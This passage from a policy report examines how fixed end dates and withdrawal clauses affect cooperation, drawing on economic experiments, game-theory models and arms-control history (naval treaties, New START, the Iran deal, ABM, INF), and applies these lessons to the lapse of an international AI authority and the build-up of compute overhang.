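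An indefinite mandate can also end if members are free to leave. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2023) models two parties who don't know at first which of them an agreement favours. They learn this as disputes arise, and either can quit once it is convinced enough that it is the loser. Such agreements can end too early or last too long, and clear precedents can shorten them by revealing the loser sooner. Members of an AI authority with no end date would therefore still have to guess how long the others will stay, though they would have no single date at which to expect trouble.

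### Known and uncertain endings in the laboratory

Economists have tested these ideas by paying students to play the prisoner's dilemma. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared known endings with random ones among 390 students in Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, players knew how many rounds each game would last. In the other half, someone rolled a die after every round to decide whether the game would continue. Dal Bó matched the games by expected length, so he compared a game of exactly four rounds with one that had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, which lasts four rounds on average.

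These are the shares of players who cooperated in each of the first four rounds, once they had played a few games:

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random: 75% chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

By the fourth round of the fixed games, cooperation was about as rare as in single-round games. It was already lower than in the random games in round one, when both groups expected the same number of rounds, so players in the fixed games seem to have looked ahead to the end. Their cooperation also fell with experience, from an average of 32% to 21% over ten four-round games, while the random games showed no such decline.

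Dal Bó's results can be used to check the renewal condition. If every round is its own term and players don't discount the future, the condition becomes T − R ≤ r(R − P)/(1 − r). He used two sets of payoffs, each with an even chance of another round, and the right-hand side was 30 for both. Cheating gained a player 35 points under the first set, so cooperation should fail, and 25 under the second, so it could hold. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Cooperation was more common where the condition was met, as the formula predicts, but most pairs failed to cooperate even there.

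Normann and Wallace (2004) found no clear effect in a smaller experiment, reported in the discussion paper *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*. They assigned ten pairs of students to each of four endings, and every pair played one game of at least 22 rounds. Players cooperated 42% of the time when they knew the game would end after round 22, and 51% when they knew only that it would last at least that long. Two other groups had either a one-in-six or a five-in-six chance of another round after round 22. They cooperated 60% and 61% of the time, although theory predicts that cooperation should fail at one in six.

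None of these differences was statistically significant, but ten pairs per group could easily have been too few to detect a real one. Among the pairs with a known end, three cooperated almost every time and three almost never did. The known end did significantly reduce cooperation in the last three rounds, while the other endings did not. The published version, *The Impact of the Termination Rule on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment* (Normann and Wallace, 2012), also found no significant effect on average cooperation, and suggests that people may need practice before backward induction affects what they do.

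In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), students in New York got that practice by playing 20 or 30 games in a row, each with a new partner and a known end after four or eight rounds. Some had "easy" payoffs, with a small reward for cheating and a small loss for being cheated, while others had "difficult" payoffs, where both were larger.

To compare the games, Embrey and colleagues calculated how confident a player must be in the partner before it pays to start by cooperating. They considered only two kinds of player, one who always cheats and one who cooperates until the other cheats. The required confidence is

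ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g)

H is the number of rounds, g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperative partner, and ℓ is the loss from being cheated. Both g and ℓ are measured in multiples of R − P, the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the easy game with eight rounds, g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42, so a player needs to be about 19% sure that the partner is willing to cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. The cooperation rates below come from the second half of the longer sessions.

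| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |

The end date nearly eliminated cooperation in the last round of every game, but most players still began the easy eight-round game by cooperating. The two games that required the same confidence that the other player would cooperate had statistically similar rates of first-round cooperation, although one was twice as long. Embrey and colleagues take this as evidence that longer games help mainly because they make cooperation more valuable, not because players find it hard to reason backward through more rounds.

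With practice, players more often cooperated until a certain round and then stopped. That round moved earlier, as backward induction predicts, but only slowly. Embrey and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed five earlier experiments. The results of those experiments had seemed to conflict because learning to cooperate at the start raised average cooperation, while stopping earlier lowered it. In simulations of much longer play, cooperation in the game most favourable to it continued to decline but could remain well above zero.

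These experiments are better evidence that cooperation declines near a known end than that it never starts. It is hard to say how far the results apply to governments. No government will get to learn from taking part in thirty AI authorities, but its advisers can work out the logic without practice. The students were also playing for a few dollars and could only cooperate or cheat, while states can respond to an end date in other ways.

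### Preparing before the limits end

A state can prepare for the end of a treaty without violating it. *Breakout lead time* is the time a state needs to turn preparation into a forbidden capability. For a large AI model, preparation could mean building a data centre, buying chips and testing methods on smaller, permitted models. If this takes two years and the limits end on the last day of 2040, a state that wants to start training the next day must begin preparing by the start of 2039.

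The lead time matters most when terms are short. With a two-year lead time, a state could spend the last tenth of a twenty-year term preparing, but the last two-fifths of a five-year term. If the term were shorter than the lead time, the state might have to prepare continuously.

A state may prepare for a lapse even if it hopes for renewal. Suppose preparing takes 10 units of resources and being caught unprepared would do 50 units of harm. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of a lapse is above 20%. Other members may see the construction and be unable to tell whether it is insurance or a plan to race, so they raise their own estimates of the chance of a lapse and start preparing too. Once they have all prepared, a lapse would do each of them less harm, so they would have less reason to make concessions to prevent it.

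This argument assumes that the rules permit the preparations or that a state can hide them, and that starting late would put a state at a significant disadvantage. An authority could weaken the first assumption by restricting data centres as well as training, but stopping people from working out better methods on paper would be harder. Those improvements could add to an *overhang*, which is capability that builds up unused during a limit and can be used at once when the limit ends.

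An indefinite mandate with a withdrawal clause has a similar weakness. A state that needs two years to prepare could start a year before giving the 12 months' notice that MIRI's draft treaty requires, and the other members might not know to watch for it. With an end date, inspectors at least know when to look. But an end date also gives every member a reason to prepare at the same time, whereas a withdrawal might involve only one.

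### Investing less before a new deal

States may also put off investments that would make an agreement cheaper to keep. Bård Harstad's *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (2010) models climate treaties in which countries negotiate limits on their emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in clean energy. A country with plenty of clean energy can cut its emissions cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others ask it to make larger cuts. Countries foresee this and invest less beforehand, which economists call a *hold-up problem*.

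Suppose a clean power plant costs a country 100 and saves it 15 a year for ten years, or 150 in total, so it is worth building. But after the current treaty ends, other countries will use the next negotiation to take half of the remaining savings. If the treaty has four years left, the country keeps 60 from those years and 45 from the next six, or 105 in total, so it still builds the plant. With two years left, it keeps only 30 plus 60, or 90, so it does not build. Investment stops about three years and four months before the treaty ends.

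In Harstad's full model, countries invest too little whenever a treaty is short or close to its end. In *Climate Contracts*, Harstad (2012) recommends tightening the limits towards the end to restore some of the incentive to invest. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, Harstad finds that short-term treaties can leave countries worse off than no treaty at all.

In this model, the best arrangement is a long treaty that countries renegotiate before it ends. If the talks fail, the old limits still apply. Countries that have invested little find those limits expensive and badly need a new deal, which weakens their bargaining position. Countries invest more to avoid this, so the default outcome affects their behaviour long before the talks begin.

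*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives two reasons why a shorter treaty might still make sense. First, nobody knows what the right limits will be several decades from now. Second, if some countries have stayed out, members may prefer a short treaty, hoping that more will join the next one. Outsiders who expect the short treaty to work badly then have a stronger reason to join at the start.

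The model assumes that the treaty can limit emissions but not require investment, that countries comply with the limits while they last, and that the technology outlives the treaty. Some of this could apply to AI. A member that redesigned its industry to manage with smaller models would find strict limits easier to accept. Others might then ask it to accept stricter ones at renewal, so it might delay the redesign. But a member that adapted early would also lose less if the limits continued, and it might care more about preventing a catastrophe than about bargaining. Nobody has measured which of these effects would be larger.

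### Attacking before power shifts

The most dangerous response to an expected lapse would be an attack before the lapse. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explains how an expected shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know a peaceful settlement would be better for them. The state about to become stronger would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't make the promise believable because it will have a strong incentive to break it later.

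A simplified calculation illustrates his argument. Two states are contesting something worth 1 a year, or 10 in total when d = 0.9. War would give the winner everything but destroy a fifth of the value, leaving 8. A state with a 60% chance of winning today therefore expects 4.8 from war. If it waits a year, its chance falls to 50%. The most its rival can offer is everything this year, worth 1, and from next year only what the declining state could still win by fighting then, worth 3.6 today (0.9 × 0.5 × 8). That totals 4.6, less than the 4.8 from war, so the declining state attacks.

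If its chance fell only to 55%, waiting would be worth about 4.96 and a peaceful deal would be possible. A more destructive war would also favour peace. If war destroyed half the value, attacking would be worth 3, while waiting as its chance fell to 50% would be worth 3.25. Nuclear weapons should therefore make a state much more reluctant to strike, though it might still try sabotage or cyberattacks, which it could expect to be less destructive.

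The end of an AI authority's mandate could shift the balance of power if its limits had been holding back one state more than the others. Suppose members expect the leading AI state to build a decisive system within months of a lapse. A rival that doubts the leader will renew might then act while the limits still hold and the leader is weaker. If the rival trusted the leader to renew, it would not have this reason to act early.

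This can happen only if the shift in power is large, fast and foreseeable, and an attack could prevent it. Uncertainty about AI weakens the argument, because a rival that doesn't know whether the leader can build a decisive system has less reason to start a war over one. An indefinite mandate would not remove the danger, because a notice of withdrawal would also give rivals a date after which to fear such a shift.

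### The rush to build wind farms in 2012

The end of a US tax credit for wind power is an unusually clear example of developers timing their projects to an expiry date. The credit paid wind farms for the electricity they produced in their first ten years, but only if they began operating by the end of 2012. Developers installed about 13 gigawatts of capacity that year, a record at the time, and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013.

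Congress renewed the credit in the first days of January 2013, but by then the risk of a lapse had already led developers to rush to finish their projects. The renewal also changed the rule so that a project qualified if construction began by the end of 2013. Developers could start that year and finish later, which explains part of the low figure for 2013. The two figures therefore exaggerate how much building the deadline prevented, but they leave little doubt that it affected the timing.

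Subsidies are an imperfect guide to security limits because they create opposite incentives. Wind developers hurried to build before the credit ended, whereas a state under an AI limit would prepare while the limit applied and build once it ended. Developers also had no reason to hide their work, and anyone could count the turbines. A state might conceal its preparations, so seeing no activity before a treaty expires would be weaker evidence that nothing was happening.

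An end date could have a larger effect on an AI treaty than on the wind industry. If one state prepared to train a forbidden AI model, its rivals might feel that they had to respond, whereas one company's wind farm did not threaten another company's survival. The effect could also be smaller, because a government that broke or abandoned a security treaty would risk retaliation, while a developer that met a tax deadline risked very little.

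## What states did as arms-control limits neared their end

Arms-control agreements are a closer guide than wind farms to what states might do before limits on AI end. For each agreement, it helps to know what it limited, when states began preparing for its end, what they did afterwards, and whether the end date or an older rivalry explains their behaviour. The last is hard to determine because friendly governments usually renew their agreements, so the ones that lapse tend to be between states that were already on bad terms.

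### Battleships and a two-year warning

In Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Britain and the United States could each keep up to 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries would not start building any for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this pause to the end of 1936 for the three largest navies.

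Most of the London treaty expired on 31 December 1936. The Washington treaty would have continued past that date unless one of its five parties gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time for both treaties to end together.

Japan had started preparing before it gave notice. In October 1934 its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which became the *Yamato*, a ship of about 65,000 tons. Designers worked on it for roughly three years, mostly while the treaties were in force. This broke no rule, because the treaties limited ships but did not restrict design work. Japan also built submarine tenders that its shipyards could later convert into aircraft carriers, which the treaties also limited.

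Britain designed new battleships during the notice period too, and laid down two of them on 1 January 1937, the first day it was allowed to.

| Battleship | Construction began | Entered service | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 3 years 11 months |
| *North Carolina* (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 3 years 5 months |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 4 years 1 month |

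The two-year notice period was about half as long as it took to build a battleship. A navy that did nothing until Japan gave notice could use those two years to draw plans and order guns, then start building as soon as anyone else. No navy could gain a new fleet in the first months after the limits ended, so rivals had time to respond. But they did not always know what they were responding to, because Japan hid the *Yamato* behind screens and the United States learned the true size of the ship's guns only during the war.

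Britain's hope that the limits would continue also put it at a disadvantage. A new London treaty in 1936 restricted guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. The British had already committed to 14-inch guns so that their ships would be ready on time. When Japan refused, the Americans switched to 16-inch guns, but the British kept the smaller ones because switching would have delayed the ships.

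The end date explains why Britain started two battleships on New Year's Day, but not the naval race. Japanese officers had resented their lower quota since 1922, and Japan had since conquered Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League of Nations. Italy and Germany, which the building holiday of 1930 did not bind, started large battleships before it ended. Japan chose to end a treaty that would otherwise have continued, so a later end date would probably not have kept it in.

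### Nuclear tests without a deadline

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. They had made separate promises to stop but had not signed a treaty. The American promise was for one year, and President Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959. He then let it expire, announcing that the United States was free to test again but would give warning first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

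None of the three tested a weapon for the next twenty months, although France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his scientists to prepare for tests that autumn. The Soviet government announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

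The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a series in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because President Kennedy hesitated and partly because the American testing organisation had run down during the pause. The Soviet Union was ready because it had chosen when to resume testing.

The crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun to build the Wall in August 1961, helps explain the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing, as does weapons designers' wish to test three years of new ideas. No expiry date forced the decision. The only promise with an end date had lapsed in December 1959, and nobody used the lapse to resume testing. States can evidently prepare in secret under an open-ended promise too.

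### Two strategic agreements that expired quietly

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty, but it did not limit warheads. Both sides obeyed the freeze, yet their arsenals grew quickly during those years because they fitted several warheads to each missile.

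In September 1977, with negotiations on SALT II unfinished, the US and Soviet governments separately announced that they would keep to the limits of the SALT I Interim Agreement after it expired on 3 October. They signed SALT II in 1979, and although the US Senate never approved it, both sides broadly observed its main limits. President Reagan abandoned those limits in 1986, nine years after the Interim Agreement expired, accusing the Soviet Union of violations. The United States exceeded one of them that November.

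START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It expired on 5 December 2009, before its replacement was ready. The day before, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working "in the spirit" of the treaty. They signed the replacement, New START, in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011, fourteen months after START I expired.

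Neither the United States nor Russia tried to build up its arsenal between START I and the treaty that replaced it. Both were well below the old ceilings, wanted lower ones and expected a new treaty soon, so they had little to gain from a buildup. But American inspectors left a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk when START I expired, and inspections under the new treaty began only in April 2011. Unlike limits on a government's own missiles, inspections require another country's permission.

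The quiet after START I expired also depended on politics. The new treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and the lapse let its supporters argue that every month of delay was another month without US inspectors in Russia. But if a few more senators had voted no, the gap might have lasted for years.

### New START before it expired

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range weapons ready for use, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended for up to five more. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the first Trump administration offered a short extension in late 2020 in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected the offer. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on the full five years just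 before the deadline, two weeks after Biden took office, which used up the only extension the treaty allowed.

Much of New START had stopped working long before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation over Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States then did too.

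The last Russian figures, for September 2022, showed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later State Department assessment that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. The department was confident that Russia had not gone far above the limit, but it could not be more exact without inspections.

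American officials began discussing a larger force at least two years before the treaty ended. In late 2023, a bipartisan commission recommended options for expansion. In June 2024, Pranay Vaddi, a White House official, said the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. But Biden did not order an increase in his nuclear strategy that year.

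In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to prepare for reopening submarine launch tubes. The Navy had converted four tubes on each submarine to comply with New START, and the money was for work after 1 March 2026. As with the British battleships of 1937, the treaty's end date set the timetable. Reopening the tubes would still take months or years, so even a country that planned ahead could not take immediate advantage of the treaty's lapse.

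In September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Informal promises had kept the SALT limits in place in 1977, but this time only Russia was willing to make one publicly.

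### Ten months without nuclear limits

Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits only as long as the United States did. The American position was less clear. Axios had reported talks in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month arrangement, but a Kremlin spokesman said he found an informal extension hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). A US official called New START a bad deal and rejected the Russian offer.

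The available warhead estimates are too early to show the effect of expiry. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February. Kristensen and colleagues put the Russian figure at about 1,796 in March. These totals don't show a breach of the old limits, because the researchers count weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

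Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 1,596 of the Russian warheads were on missiles, slightly above the limit of 1,550. But their estimate isn't precise enough to reveal a small excess, and they think Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. They expect their confidence to fall over time without the treaty's data.

Both countries could deploy many more warheads if they chose to. The table combines estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and from Kristensen and colleagues.

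| Weapons | What the United States could add | What Russia could add | Likely time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Hours to weeks |
| Submarines | 400–500 | 200–300 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 | Possibly years |

Breakout lead time therefore varied widely between weapons, even within one treaty. Adding nuclear weapons to bombers would have been fastest, but New START's warhead limit barely restrained this because it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. The limits did more to restrain submarines and land-based missiles, which would take longer to build up.

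On 10 February, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. If so, the Navy responded quickly to the lapse, though a few extra missiles would not necessarily take the whole force above 700 launchers or 1,550 warheads. According to Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III*, the Air Force said that, if ordered, it could add warheads to its land-based missiles and make its whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again. Kommersant adds that 30 of the 76 bombers could carry only conventional weapons.

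Six months after New START expired, Pentagon officials previewed a review of nuclear strategy but did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). They wanted more tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields and which the treaty had never limited. The association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that this shift could weaken the case for a larger strategic force. Meanwhile, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to land-based missiles.

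Inspections have not resumed, but some lesser safeguards remain. In June, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the hotlines still worked and that arrangements covering missile launches and large strategic exercises were still in place (Kunitsyna, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). Russia and the United States also agreed to restore high-level military contact on the day the limits expired.

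Talks on a new treaty were slow to start. In late September, the Kremlin complained that they should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, meeting in Shenzhen, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate.

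*Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the treaty's end did not signal the start of an arms race or commit the United States to a massive build-up. It also calls for a larger and more varied American arsenal. Senator Ed Markey warned that such an expansion would lead Russia and China to respond. On this evidence, expiry mattered mainly because it removed a legal obstacle to choices governments were already considering for other reasons.

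The most important of those reasons was China, which had never been a party to the treaty. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. World stockpiles were rising before New START expired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 9,745 warheads available for potential use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. A longer term for New START would not have restrained that growth and might have made the United States more eager to leave.

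Putin offered Russia's voluntary restraint for one year and said he would then consider whether to continue it, so the decision is due in early 2027. Neither side can inspect the other before then.

### The Iran deal's many end dates

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers had a schedule of end dates. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at much higher levels, in a bomb. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

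| Date | What would end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The UN restrictions on trade in conventional arms |
| October 2023 | The UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| From 2024 | Limits on advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would start to ease |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the power to restore UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium |
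| January 2031 | The caps on enrichment (3.67%) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kilograms) |
| 2036 and 2041 | Extra monitoring of centrifuge parts and then of uranium ore |
| Never | Iran's promise not to seek nuclear weapons |

Critics, including the Israeli government, argued that Iran could comply with the deal, wait for the limits to end and then build a large enrichment industry legally and without sanctions. Obama's officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb while the main limits lasted. Obama conceded in a 2015 interview that after about thirteen years, that time might shrink almost to zero. Supporters replied that many years of limits were better than none, that some inspections would continue indefinitely, and that Iran would not have accepted permanent limits.

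Nobody found out who was right about the later end dates, because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, according to UN inspectors. In July 2019 it exceeded the cap on its uranium stockpile and the 3.67% limit on enrichment, which was due to last another eleven and a half years. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% usual for weapons.

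Iran broke the limits while they still applied, after losing much of what it had received for accepting them, so their expiry did not directly cause that growth. But the end dates contributed indirectly, since Trump cited them as one of his reasons for leaving the agreement, along with Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. A distant expiry date can weaken an agreement early if one party thinks waiting will leave it worse off.

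The UN restrictions on Iran's arms and missiles ended on schedule. In August 2020 the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend the arms restrictions. When the missile restrictions ended in 2023, the European Union and Britain kept their own sanctions. Members of an agreement can sometimes preserve part of an expiring limit through their own laws, but those laws don't bind anyone else.

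The October 2025 date had a clearer effect. Resolution 2231 let a party to the deal complain that Iran had broken it. UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The negotiators chose this default so that Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, and so that Western powers would have something close to the reverse veto they had used over Iraq.

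Britain, France and Germany could have started this process at almost any time after 2019, but they waited until 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the power ended. The thirty-day wait meant they had to start by about 18 September to be sure of finishing in time. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States. Iran did not meet these conditions, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

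Iran's growing stockpile and reduced cooperation with inspectors also gave the Europeans reason to act, but these problems were several years old. Only the approaching date explains why the Europeans used the power that August. A government that is about to lose a power may use it because it won't get another chance. This can force a decision that diplomats have postponed, but it can also commit them to a confrontation at a bad moment. Iran responded to the return of sanctions by declaring void an inspection arrangement it had reached only weeks before.

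Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, four months before Resolution 2231 was due to end. The attack resembles Powell's account of a state attacking before its rival grows stronger, but the two states feared the uranium and expertise Iran had already built up, and there is little sign that the October date prompted the attack.

### Two treaties with no end date

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

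The United States began preparing before it gave notice of withdrawal. Work to clear a site for missile silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, started in 2001, and the military broke ground for the silos on 15 June 2002, two days after the withdrawal took effect. It placed the first interceptors there in 2004. The six-month notice period was far too short to build a working defence, but long enough for construction to start almost as soon as the withdrawal took effect.

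Russia responded to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by announcing that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. The two countries had signed a treaty to reduce their warheads in May 2002, and they did not immediately race to build more. The longer-term effects may have been worse. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's nuclear modernisation seems partly to reflect its leaders' long-held belief that American missile defence could undermine their ability to retaliate. Russia was still testing a new heavy missile, the Sarmat, in 2026, so a response to withdrawal can take decades to appear.

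The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* notes that this eliminated a class of missiles that could reach their targets in under ten minutes. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the ban, and Russia denied it. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had used this missile in the war.

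The United States gave six months' notice of its withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The treaty allowed research on such missiles, and Congress had funded some before the treaty ended. Russia offered a moratorium on deploying similar weapons, then abandoned it in August 2025, citing American deployments.

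### Expiry and withdrawal compared

The next table shows how soon a party did something that each agreement had forbidden.

| Limit | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Japanese notice and expiry, 1936 | Britain started two battleships the next day |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Soviet decision, 1961 | The Soviet Union tested within two days of announcing it |
| SALT I | Expiry, 1977 | Both sides promised to keep the limits |
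| START I | Expiry, 2009 | Both sides stayed below the limits, but inspections stopped |
| New START | Expiry, 2026 | No confirmed breach of the main limits by December 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | US withdrawal, 2018 | The United States restored sanctions within months, and Iran passed the enrichment cap after 14 months |
| ABM Treaty | US withdrawal, 2002 | The United States started building silos after two days |
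| INF Treaty | US withdrawal, 2019 | The United States tested a banned type of missile after 16 days |

This table does not show that expiry is safer than withdrawal. Governments usually withdraw from a treaty because they already want to do something it forbids, so they can be expected to do it soon afterwards. A treaty with an end date expires whether or not any government is ready to do what it forbade. If the ABM Treaty had been due to expire in 2002, the Bush administration would presumably have let it lapse and built the same silos.

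Three expiries without a rapid build-up are also weak evidence. If each expiry of strategic limits had a 50% chance of being followed by a rapid build-up, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none after three. The evidence is even weaker because New START ended only recently and the same two rivals made all three agreements. Both already had thousands of warheads, so a few hundred more would have given neither a decisive advantage.

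Governments plan around a known end date. Britain timed work to begin once the naval treaties' limits had ended, and the US Congress did the same with New START. Governments also prepare when there is no set date, as the Soviet tests and the Alaskan silos show. In most of these cases, governments wanted to build because of an existing rivalry, and the end date or notice period affected when they started.

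## What would happen when an AI authority's mandate ran out

New ships and missiles took months or years to build, so rivals usually had time to respond when an arms-control treaty ended. Their time to respond after an AI authority lapsed would depend on what the authority had been doing.

### What a lapse would end

An authority might only assess AI systems and report on their risks, as the UN's scientific panel does. It might limit AI development, as in MIRI's draft treaty, or build and hold the most capable systems itself, as Forethought proposes.

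| Body | What a lapse would end | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses AI | Official reports and any right to test developers' systems | Published findings, testing methods and experts |
| Limits AI | The ban on large training runs, inspections and controls on research | Chips, better algorithms and trained researchers |
| Builds AI | The members' legal authority over the project | Data centres, staff, model weights and AI systems already running |

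*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model.

An assessing body could probably lapse with the least harm, because governments could hire the same experts again. The main danger is that something important happens during the gap. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that nobody can tell in advance when AI development will pass a point of no return. But it also says that current tests translate poorly into levels of risk, so a working assessor might miss that point too.

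The lapse of a limiting body could be dangerous almost at once. In the regime that Barnett describes, governments move AI chips out of small clusters and into large data centres that inspectors can monitor. Developers also need large data centres for large training runs, so once the inspectors left, a government could start a forbidden run on chips that the treaty had brought together.

If the limits on training had worked, there would be no dangerous model weights when the mandate ran out. If a developer had trained a dangerous model anyway, renewing the mandate might not contain it. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

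### How much capability could build up under a limit

While the limits applied, researchers could keep finding ways to train AI models with less computation. If their improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after T years a training run of any size could achieve what would have taken gᵀ times as much computation when the limits began.

| Yearly gain (g) | After two years | After five years | After ten years |
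|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 58 |
| 3 | 9 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 6 | 36 | 7,776 | About 60 million |

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10,000 chips three months to train when the treaty begins, and the number of chips needed falls by a factor of g each year. Five years later, the same job would take about 1,300 of those chips if g is 1.5, about 41 if g is 3, and one or two if g is 6. Inspectors could easily find a cluster of 1,300 chips, but they would struggle to find one or two.

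Members would have to keep lowering the computation limit on training runs to stop the same systems from being built. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international AGI project and a moratorium for everyone else, which relies on such a limit. The paper concedes that a threshold may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build.

New chips would add to the overhang. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years. If efficiency also tripled every year, developers would end up with 7,776 times as much effective computation, the same as if efficiency had grown sixfold every year with no new chips.

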